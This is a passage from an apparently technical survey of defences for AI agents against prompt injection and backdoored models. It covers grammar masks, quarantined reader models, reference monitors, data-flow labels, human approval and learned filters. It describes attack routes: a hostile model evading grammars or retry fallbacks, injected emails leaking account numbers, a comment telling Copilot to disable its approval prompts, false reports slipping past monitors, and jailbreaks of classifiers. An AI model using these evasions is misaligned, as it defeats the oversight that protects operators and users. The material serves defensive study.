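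vLLM's connection to XGrammar has had a different problem. walterbm (2026) describes requests that hung forever because the matcher rejected a token and the engine logged the error without ending the request. The proposed fix stops the request and marks it as failed. In July 2026 a user report, *tool_choice*, included logs in which a later version of vLLM terminated requests after the grammar rejected tokens from the GLM-5.2 model. Termination protects whatever would have received the output, but it also lets a compromised model deny service.

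A more serious weakness is that the mask can stay off while everything appears normal. By default, vLLM's *structured outputs* settings leave the grammar off while a model writes its reasoning. sfbemerk (2026) reported a bug in this arrangement in *Grammar ignored when reasoning ends within speculated tokens*. Some engines guess several tokens ahead to save time, and when the reasoning ended inside such a batch, vLLM ignored the grammar.

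In Modular's serving software, if the developer lets the model decide whether to call a tool, the grammar switches on only when the model produces the token that starts a tool call. A hostile model can omit that token, so the permitted set includes any text. If the developer requires a tool call, the grammar applies from the first token after any reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing structured outputs in the API* shows that refusals in its service also fall outside the schema, arriving as free text in a separate field. An application that trusts this field or the reasoning has a larger permitted set than its schema defines.

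### One model to read, another to act

Constrained decoding can also limit what one model passes to another. The principle behind such designs, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. One such design, which they credit to the developer Simon Willison, uses two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model uses the tools without ever reading that text.

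The two models still need to exchange some information. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounting department. A quarantined model reads each file and returns only true or false to indicate whether it is an invoice. Another model then writes and sends the email. An attacker could write a malicious file that is wrongly marked as an invoice, but they could have achieved the same thing by submitting a real invoice. A good test for an acceptable output is that the attacker gains nothing they could not have gained without the attack.

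*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. The quarantined model may pass on numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may combine several of these in one message, including in short lists, but each list has a fixed maximum length because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence. A structured-outputs feature enforces the format. The quarantined model can pass on free text only as a sealed variable, which ordinary software inserts where needed and the privileged model never sees.

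The researchers built three agents in this way:

- A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent uses the median of each score, so one hostile review usually has little effect.
- A calendar agent receives a list of meeting times chosen from fixed slots. It never sees the other person's emails.
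- A bug-fixing agent receives a category for the bug, the expected scale of the fix, and a list of file numbers and line numbers. A planner that sees only this information and a clean copy of the code writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the bug report then picks one, but can return only the plan's number.

They compared each agent with an ordinary version that read the untrusted text directly.

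| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks successful, ordinary | Attacks successful, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The argument from types is stronger evidence than the zeros, because it covers injections that nobody has tried, while each test used a single prepared injection. But the argument applies only to text that goes through the quarantined model. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page itself, so a seller could get instructions to it by planting them in a product description. In the calendar agent, the sealed meeting description ends up in the user's calendar, where another assistant might later read it as ordinary text.

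The two GPT-4o agents showed no measurable loss in performance, while the bug-fixing agent solved about 42 fewer of its 180 bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the information a programmer gets from the wording of a bug report, which file numbers and categories can't convey. They had removed feature requests from the benchmark. Such requests would probably suit the method even less, since the privileged model would need to know what the new feature should do. Finding a workable format for bug reports took considerable testing, and every application needs at least two models. A planted report can still send the agent to the wrong file, which they class as misinformation and exclude from their guarantee.

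The design also assumes that the acting model is uncompromised. The operator can treat the reading model as fully hostile, whether because of injected text or altered weights. But if both roles run on the same backdoored weights, the acting model may misuse its tools without being prompted by the untrusted text. An operator who has to use weights of doubtful origin could give them the reading role and reserve the tools for a trusted model.

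### Shell commands

A shell command is a much harder case than a meeting time. Bash, a common language for giving commands to a computer, can read files, delete them, open network connections and chain these steps on one line. NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* tests whether a grammar helps small models write Bash. The company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, generated grammars from the commands' help text and tried them on 13 models and 299 tasks.

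One task asked a model with 360 million parameters to delete the files named in a list. Partway through the command, its highest-scoring next token was a line break, which would have left the command incomplete. The mask allowed 37 tokens and excluded the line break. The scores NVIDIA gives imply that, among those 37, the token beginning the correct next command had more than 99% of the probability. The model was already close to the correct output, and the grammar corrected an error in form.

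The grammar raised the average pass rate from 62.5% to 75.2%. The smallest Qwen3 model improved most, from 16.7% to 59.2%, while one of the strongest models gained only two points. Across all 3,887 combinations of model and task, the grammar fixed 676 failures and broke 181 attempts that would have passed without it. Some broke because a grammar was missing a valid form, others because it conflicted with how the model would normally have solved the task. On loops, chained commands and other complex constructions, the average pass rate fell from 69.4% to 69.0%.

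These results measure reliability, and NVIDIA reports no attacks on the system. NVIDIA cautions that the grammar isn't meant to prove that accepted commands are safe. One of its sample grammars allows a connection to any server name and port, including an attacker's. NVIDIA suggests stricter rules, such as allowing only encrypted web addresses, requiring time limits and forbidding destructive options. Each rule permits fewer commands, but a command that deletes the wrong file still has the same form as one that deletes the right one.

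The test system also had a fallback that would be unsafe with a hostile model. If a separate parser found a syntax error in the constrained command, the system sent the error back to the model and let it try again without the grammar. This is sensible when the aim is to complete more tasks, but a hostile model could deliberately fail the first attempt and then produce commands the grammar would have blocked.

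### What the constraint costs

According to XGrammar's documentation, constrained decoding has little effect on quality, since a model that already produces correct output is unaffected and one that doesn't will at least get the structure right. This is true when the model's normal answer is in the permitted format. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes what happens when it isn't. A model that would naturally write "The answer is 14." gives very little probability to the opening brace of a JSON object. Once the mask has forced the brace and a few more unlikely tokens, the model has to continue from text it would hardly ever have written, and its later choices can be worse.

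The size of this effect at each step depends on S, the total probability of the allowed tokens. The mask multiplies each allowed token's probability by 1/S, so the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the masked distribution is from the original, is log(1/S). In the payment example, this is log₂(1/0.0011), or about 9.8 bits. These divergences add up over the output. In the paper's toy example, S was below 0.53 throughout and near zero for the first tokens.

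Developers can reduce the drawbacks of masking for a healthy model. XGrammar recommends describing the required format in the prompt, so that the model already favours allowed tokens. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the mask during training and rewards the model for good complete outputs. The guarantee does not depend on either technique.

The larger drawback is that some tasks need outputs that a small permitted set cannot express. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and they propose agents that do less. An operator may be glad to give up generality in a payment system or a shop. But someone who bought an assistant to write reports cannot replace its sentences with numbers and listed choices, and a grammar that allows ordinary prose also allows false statements and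 hidden information.

Even then, the operator can constrain part of the output. In the vendor example, the summary has to be free text, but the recipient doesn't. The application can build a grammar for this one request in which the only valid address is the user's own. The stranger's address has probability zero, whatever the document told the model to do, provided that the attacker can't influence the grammar. A fixed list of valid addresses is less useful for an assistant that may write to any of a company's customers, because a customer may be entitled to one document and not to another, and the list doesn't reflect which files the assistant opened before it wrote the email.

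## The case for checking actions outside the model

A reference monitor approves or refuses each tool call before it runs. It can use information that a grammar usually lacks, including the user's request, the files the agent has opened and the messages it has already sent. It may therefore allow an email to a customer in one session but refuse the same email in another because the agent has opened someone else's file.

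Aljumaily and colleagues trace the idea of checking a program's actions from outside the program to a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. They also describe an agent that obeys injected text as a "confused deputy", a term from 1988 for a program that holds one party's authority while another party steers it. An outside monitor doesn't stop injected text from steering the agent, but it limits the authority the agent can use.

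Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that a prompt instruction to "always ask before deleting" cannot replace a monitor that requires proof of approval before the deletion tool runs. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, express the difference as a bound. If an agent proposes an unauthorised action with probability p, and an outside check wrongly passes such a proposal with probability at most r, then an unauthorised action executes with probability at most r × p. Warnings in the prompt can only lower p. Their threat model excludes altered weights, but the bound holds whatever makes p high. With a fully compromised model, p is 1, so the operator can reduce the bound only by lowering r. An attacker who chooses the proposals will also look for ones that the check misses, so a low average miss rate is not enough.

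### Permissions for one task

Ordinary software permissions belong to an account and stay the same across tasks. An assistant that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak a document by reading it and then emailing it, although neither action breaks a rule. Muruaga's system prohibits the combination. Software outside the model records the actions in each session and refuses any request that would complete a forbidden pair.

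A stricter design gives the agent only what the current task needs. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, use the example of an agent that has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. Before the agent starts, the application installs a contract with these terms:

- The body of the email must carry the label "Public" and must come from a function called Sanitize, which selects the approved fields.
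- The recipient must match the address that a designated directory lookup returned for Alice.
- The agent may attempt to send only one email.

The agent refers to stored values by handles and never supplies the values, so it can't submit the private report under the summary's name. When it proposes to send an email, the monitor retrieves the body and recipient, checks them against the contract and deducts the one permitted attempt before the mail tool runs. The monitor therefore blocks a second email even if the first never arrived. It also blocks a different public text addressed to Alice, because Sanitize didn't produce it.

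This contract would stop a backdoored model from sending the report to a stranger, as long as the application has translated the user's request into the right rules.

### Labels that follow the data

Other monitors decide by tracking where data came from. In Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, whose corresponding author works at the vendor Archestra, each piece of data has a label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read it and t is its level of trust. When an agent takes in two pieces of data, the labels combine as

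(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

Suppose an agent reads a trusted payroll file that only Ann and Bob may see, then a suspicious web page that anyone may see. The agent's label becomes ({Ann, Bob}, suspicious). The monitor will now block an email to Carol, because she isn't among the permitted readers. It will also block a payment that requires trusted input, because the trust level has dropped.

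FORGE, the monitor from Palumbo and colleagues, treats every message from a model as dependent on everything in the history that the model received, without trying to work out whether a particular item, such as a web page, really influenced it. This can block a harmless action when a dependency is unnecessary, but leaving out a real dependency can hide an attack. This caution lets the method work with a hostile model, because the decision doesn't rely on the model's account of what it used.

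But the labels can only become more restrictive. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label is too restrictive for a call, no further reading can make the call acceptable. An agent that opens one suspicious page may be unable to do some kinds of work for the rest of the session. They propose that the agent either read the page in a disposable branch that can return only values from a fixed set, much like the quarantined model in the previous section, or seek approval for one exact call. Across 1,320 test episodes with these protections, they observed no successful attacks, and agents completed 64.2–91% of tasks, depending on the setting.

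### One injected email

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes a user, Alice, who asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has a tool for fetching web pages, and its plan includes looking up her private account number. An attack on it would proceed as follows:

1. A trusted planner, which has seen only Alice's request, fixes the steps: look up the account number, read the email, show Alice a summary.
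2. The agent looks up the account number.
3. The agent asks to read the email. The monitor allows this and, at the same moment, withdraws the web-fetching tool.
4. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the web address. The model obeys and proposes the call.
5. The monitor finds that the agent no longer has the tool and refuses. The attacker's site receives nothing.
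6. The plan continues, and Alice gets a summary.

If the monitor had not withdrawn the tool in step 3, the attacker's server would have received the account number. Even a delay of one step would have given the model a chance to make the call.

A monitor with FORGE's rules would also refuse the call, because the call sends data outside and depends on both an untrusted email and sensitive data. These rules keep the tool available in sessions where the agent has read nothing sensitive. Withdrawing the tool is simpler, but it also blocks tasks that need it. If Alice had asked for a reply to the email, the agent could not have sent one. Neither monitor checks whether the summary in step 6 is true.

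### Thirteen tasks and a model that always obeys

Aljumaily and colleagues compared these approaches with defences inside the prompt. They built a working environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Injected text reaches the agent through five tools that read web pages, files, emails and databases. The other seven act on the world, for instance by sending email, deleting files, running shell commands or setting the target value of industrial equipment. A separate program checked every executed action against what the user's request authorised, using the same standard for every defence.

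The experiment compared four monitors. The weakest only checks that the tool is on an allowed list. Two more check the arguments, one naively and one with code hardened against disguised values. The strictest grants permissions only for the current task and stops confidential data from leaving. The table gives the results against the simulated compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in its library. Harm is the severity of the worst action executed, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as severe.

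| Defence | Attacks successful | Severe actions | Average harm | Ordinary tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 99% |
| Marked text and a detector | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 96% |
| Allowed list of tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 | 98% |
| Naive argument checks | 92% | 62% | 7.08 | 96% |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.92 | 98% |
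| Task-bound permissions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 98% |

The 100% attack success rate against prompt defences is close to an assumption. In the simulation, these defences make the model less likely to act on injected text, but a fully compromised model acts on it every time. The monitors' results are more informative because the researchers ran real checking code against the attacks. The strictest monitor's 23.1% means that attacks succeeded on three of 13 tasks. Since the attacker tries everything, it succeeds on any task where the monitor has a gap.

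For less compromised models, the team varied how readily the simulated model obeyed a single injection. Attack success ranged from 2.2% to 98.2% with a warning in the prompt, and from 0.5% to 7.7% with the strictest monitor.

These numbers make the strictest monitor look better than it is, because its permissions are identical to the list that the judging program uses. A real operator has to write permissions without seeing such a list. Aljumaily's team acknowledge that the monitor's near-zero results on the attacks it covers are partly true by construction.

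The team then replaced the simulation with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 156 attack episodes on each model with each defence. With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%. The call executed in 2 episodes (1.3%) with the smaller model and 12 (7.7%) with the larger. All 14 came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure. If the episodes were spread evenly over the tasks, each task had 12, so the larger model wrote the false report every time.

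The monitor did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed. The larger model completed 99% with or without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 50% to 71% with the monitor, because without one it often took unauthorised actions that no attack had prompted. However, with the larger model, the monitor let through more of these static attacks than marked text and a detector, which stopped them all.

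Both Qwen models in the study had unmodified weights, so the evidence that a monitor withstands a backdoored model comes from the simulation and from the logic of the design. Muruaga came closer to testing this by inserting the attack's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the model had obeyed. On AgentDojo, successful data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to 0%. Rules about the purpose of the session cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. However, each test used a prepared attack call, and a hostile model could search for one that the rules allow.

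### The false report

The user had asked for the pressure report, so the monitor correctly let the agent write it. The attacker changed only the report's contents. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking can't reduce this kind of attack, which also includes putting a phishing link in the body of a permitted email.

Their finding that none of the remaining harm was severe depends on how they scored it. They gave each tool a fixed severity score, so writing any file scores 3, even if the file is a false pressure report that could lead an engineer to leave a dangerous vessel running. They advise operators who would rate such content higher to adjust the threshold for human review.

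In a few fields, fixed code can check the content as well. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, consider an agent that schedules engine maintenance. If the agent reports that a healthy engine has three operating cycles left, a monitor that checks only permissions and data origins will allow the call. ConfGuard compares the estimate with the engine's history, because remaining life can't rise and can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. It then uses fixed rules to determine how urgent the maintenance is and rejects the agent's decision if it doesn't match.

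On a standard set of engine data, the history check sent 2.7% of clean readings to a human planner. It misses attacks that leave the urgency correct but corrupt other parts of the work order. The monitor also has nothing to compare most reports with, because they describe things that don't follow a known physical law.

### Faulty code and missing rules

How well the monitors in the study worked depended mostly on how carefully the researchers had written them. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 effective variants of their attacks, many of which disguise a forbidden argument as a permitted one. The allowed list of tools let through 27 variants, the naive argument checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound permissions 1.

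A monitor can pass a standard set of attacks and still have serious gaps that an operator could easily overlook. When attackers didn't vary their arguments, 21% of attacks on the larger Qwen model succeeded against naive checks and 22% against hardened ones. When a simulated attacker adapted over 25 attempts, the success rates were 84.6% against naive checks and 30.8% against hardened ones.

Missing rules do similar damage. When each rule in the strictest policy had an 80% chance of being present, the compromised model's average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62. At 60%, the average was 3.21, and with no rules it was 10.

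Even small policies are hard to get right. In the report example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, the contract specified only the last step that produced the email's body, so an agent could run Sanitize on text an attacker had supplied and send the result to Alice. The researchers closed this gap by adding a rule about where Sanitize gets its input.

They also show that widening a permission can stop an agent from doing something it was previously allowed to do. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor searches those permissions in that order. An administrator widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, though it can delete A a second time. Their software checks revisions for lost workflows. In a set of 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, it certified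 all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. Certification doesn't establish that a revision is safe, since raising the limit on emails from one to two preserves every old workflow but also allows a second email.

FORGE can use a language model to translate written instructions into formal rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation is not guaranteed to be correct and may omit or invent a condition, so someone has to validate the rules before the monitor enforces them.

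### Human approval

If fixed rules can't cover everything, an operator might ask a person to approve risky actions. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the compromised model still took a severe action in 100% of episodes when there was human approval but no monitor.

The simulated reviewer initially catches 90% of forbidden requests. This rate falls with workload, and each earlier request in the attack lowers it by a further 7%. After ten earlier requests, a reviewer with no other workload catches about 44% (0.9 × 0.93¹⁰). Removing both effects helped little, because a reviewer who misses one request in ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of missing at least one of 20. Without them, 92.6% of episodes still ended in a severe action.

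A fixed limit on requests works better than a more alert reviewer. When the system allowed one request per episode and automatically denied the rest, severe actions fell to 17.3% of episodes, and the agent still completed 95.4% of ordinary tasks.

Asking a person to approve severe actions added nothing when the strictest monitor was in place, because the monitor had already blocked all of them. Having a person review minor permitted actions in sessions where the model had read untrusted text cut successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%, and required 0.57 requests per ordinary task. All these figures are based on an assumed reviewer who can usually tell a false report from a true one, but real reviewers may lack the information to do so.

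The scope of the approval also matters. In another example from *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then allows the next email of any kind. The model first sends an email containing her private data, which uses up the approval and blocks her reply. If the approval covers only the exact text and recipient of her reply, the monitor blocks the email containing her data. The model must also be unable to change the approval setting. Dongol cites a 2025 vulnerability in which a source file contained a comment instructing GitHub Copilot's agent to turn off its own approval prompts.

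### Tasks the agent can no longer do

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. Each value carries a record of where it may go, and an interpreter checks that record at every tool call. Untrusted text can supply a value but can't add a step to the program. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

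Developers of competing systems have measured much larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on. Differences in models, adaptations and policies probably account for much of the gap between these results and the original 77%, and each competitor had an interest in the comparison. But *The LLMbda Calculus* gives a plausible explanation, which is that the rules on data flow are so strict that many tasks become impossible. For example, if a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a file, a rule against acting on untrusted data forbids the task.

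Looser rules interfere less with ordinary tasks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites results for Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may pass to them. On AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. During attacks, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. Muruaga's system lowered completion by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. With FORGE, agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% with a prompt defence alone and 33.2% under a stricter data-flow policy.

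*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports completion rates comparable to CaMeL's using one ordinary agent and a type system that tracks permissions. An operator may therefore not need CaMeL's separate planner and interpreter.

A monitor can even improve an agent's performance when the rules describe how to do the job properly. In a test of airline customer service, Palumbo and colleagues turned the company's rules on refunds and cancellations into a policy. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% because the monitor blocked mistakes and gave the agent the reasons.

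### What the proofs assume

Several systems from 2026 come with mathematical proofs, some of them checked by computer. Each proof covers a particular property under particular conditions.

| Work | What the proof establishes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga | No permitted sequence of actions contains a forbidden combination | The list of combinations is complete, and the system handles one request at a time |
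| Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues | A certified change to the permissions preserves every declared workflow | Calls run one at a time, outside services respond identically under both policies, and the code that connects the agent to the checker is correct |
| Kravchenko and colleagues | A hostile model can't release data against the rules unless a registered authority has the power to approve it | The monitor, tool descriptions and data-cleaning functions are correct |
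| Dongol | Withdrawing every tool an injection could call, before the first untrusted read takes effect, prevents leaks beyond those the task already allows | A trusted planner fixes the steps in advance, and each injection causes a single call |

Dongol's result holds however the model interprets injected text, but it doesn't cover every compromised model. In his framework, the model departs from the plan only when it obeys something it has read, and the timing of these departures doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's refusals. A backdoored model might call the web-fetching tool before the email arrives, while the tool is still available. An operator who suspects that the weights are compromised should withhold the tool from the start, unless the task requires it.

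All four proofs also assume that the monitor can determine what a call will do. This is reasonable for a function that sends one email to one address, but much harder to achieve for the shell commands in the previous section. *Tether* (2026) watches the system calls that a command makes while a separate layer holds back the command's file changes, and it intercepts outgoing network requests. From these it infers simpler actions such as reading, copying and uploading. Since nobody can in general reconstruct how data moved through an arbitrary program, *Tether* assumes that every flow that could have happened did, so it will block some harmless commands.

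A system proven to preserve integrity may also allow an outcome that the user would call an attack. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol considers an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Under his definition, an injected instruction to make an extra payment to Mallory violates integrity, because no invoice could make an uncompromised agent pay twice. An instruction to change the payee to Mallory does not violate it, because an invoice naming her would have had the same effect. The user loses the money in both cases, and preventing the second loss requires checking whether the invoice is genuine.

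## The case for learned filters

A recipe for a nerve agent can pass every check on form and permission, because it is ordinary prose in a place where the model may write prose. A learned filter can block the recipe because of what it means, but it can't catch everything those checks miss. For example, it would probably pass the false pressure report from the previous section, since only the gauge shows that the report is false.

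A learned filter is also separate from the model. It has its own weights, so abliterating the model leaves it unchanged. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for agents, says more generally that a check on the response may still block it after an attack has influenced the agent. A filter that reads only text gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it. Its error rate can still change, because a compromised model may write different texts from those the developers tested the filter on.

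A learned filter can also be less separate from the model it guards than it looks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built their first filters by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. That is reasonable for Anthropic, which trained the model and trusts it. But if an operator builds a filter from the same downloaded model it will guard, and that model contains a backdoor, the filter could inherit it.

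### From a score to a blocked reply

Chat services display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore scores the reply after every token. It is a language model with an added layer that uses its internal state to estimate the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the part written so far. When a score exceeds a threshold, the service stops the reply.

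Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.72. The service stops at the fourth token, but the user has already seen the first three.

To train the classifier, Sharma and colleagues gave each complete text a label y, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t),

where p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens and the sum runs over every position in the text. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t for a harmful text and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake costs the most. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets how much it counts. During training, the researchers gradually replaced p_t with the highest estimate up to that point. This matches how the service works, because one high score ends the reply for good.

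The filter usually stopped harmful replies early enough. On 10,000 outputs from attempted attacks, the combined input and output filters blocked 96.7%. In 117 attempts (1.17%), a language model graded the text a user would have seen before the block as already harmful. An operator can avoid such leaks by holding back the whole reply until the filter has finished scoring it. This is easy for an email or a tool call but makes a chat feel slow.

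A filter also depends on the software around it. During testing, an error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, which at first looked like a successful attack on the classifier. Filters also have to be running, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month gap in filtering.

### Where to set the threshold

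A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output filters and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

Small error rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 of these and blocks 0.38% of the harmless ones. It will block about 3,800 harmless requests, or 40 for each harmful one it catches. If it blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, the number falls to about 500, or about five for each harmful one it catches.

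Filters can also fail badly on unusual but harmless material. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. A filter's strictness can matter as much as the model's ability. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 0, 4 or 34 of 50 cyber trials depending on its filter settings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

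Some wrongful blocks happen because the filter checks the request instead of the reply. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) points out that models often answer risky requests with a refusal or a warning, and blocking those requests prevents no harm. The paper's filter, OutGuard, uses the model's hidden states to predict whether the reply will be harmful, and counts refusals and warnings as safe.

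This advantage shrinks when the model is abliterated, because fewer risky requests lead to safe replies. OutGuard also relies on the internals of the model it guards, so an operator who suspects the weights are compromised would do better with a filter that uses only the text.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most extensive tests of learned filters. Its researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of topics to allow and block. A language model then writes harmful and harmless examples for each topic, which the researchers vary through translation, paraphrase and known attack styles. If a new kind of harm appears, they can add it to the list and generate new training data for the filter.

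For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards provides. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to deploy.

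An improved version for chemical weapons had much smaller drawbacks. It cut the success rate of a prepared set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. However, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field.

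In later tests, attackers got past the first generation of classifiers by splitting up or disguising harmful content. To counter this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it increased compute by half. The researchers then added a first classifier that uses less compute, so that the exchange classifier had to read only about 10% of traffic.

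The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations at each token. It averages this score over recent tokens, so that one odd token doesn't set it off. When the average is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange. The system combines the two raw scores as

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

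The table compares the four systems. A "serious success" is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with those answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Serious successes | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
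| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then external classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The evidence that the final system is more secure is weaker, because it rests on one success in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for its rate would be about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all three other systems. The systems also guarded different Claude models. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two external classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

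The size of the drop in wrongful refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for separate input and output filters. The two middle systems refused less often than the final one.

The probe reads the guarded model's activations, which is a problem if someone may have tampered with the weights. Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output. This is plausible for attackers who can only write prompts, but one who trains the weights can also shape the activations. If the probe's score stays low as a result, the external classifier never reads the exchange. Even plain abliteration changes the activations, so a probe fitted to the original model may need retraining. The two external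 classifiers don't depend on the guarded model, but they use about eight times as much compute as the final system.

### What the filter contributes

Most published tests measure a filter and a model together, and the model itself may be stopping many of the attacks. Sharma and colleagues separated the two on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on one trained to refuse. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. Refusals seem to contribute little here, but the participants had written these prompts to get past a system that included refusals. Many had also changed their question so much that even the model without safety training gave no useful answer.

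Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the filter's share directly in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their filters check each request before the model receives it. A blocked request gets a fixed message and never reaches the model, so the researchers could count the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately. They tested the WildGuard classifier in front of two open models, with 100 harmful prompts in each setting.

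| What the filter read | Filter's blocks | Model's refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% is an artefact of the test, because no deployed filter would receive the original request behind a disguised one. In the realistic text setting, the model produced more than half of the refusals. If an operator replaced that model with an abliterated one that refused nothing, the filter would still block 28–30 of the 100 requests, but the other 70 or so would reach the model. Some of its answers might be useless, since a model can fail to decode a disguised request, but the operator would have lost more than half of the protection.

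Pixtral-12B, one of the two models, refuses little, so its results indicate how much filters can add. When harmful requests were in images, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a filter. Two filters that read only text left the rate at 59% and 61%, while a filter that also reads images cut it to 2%.

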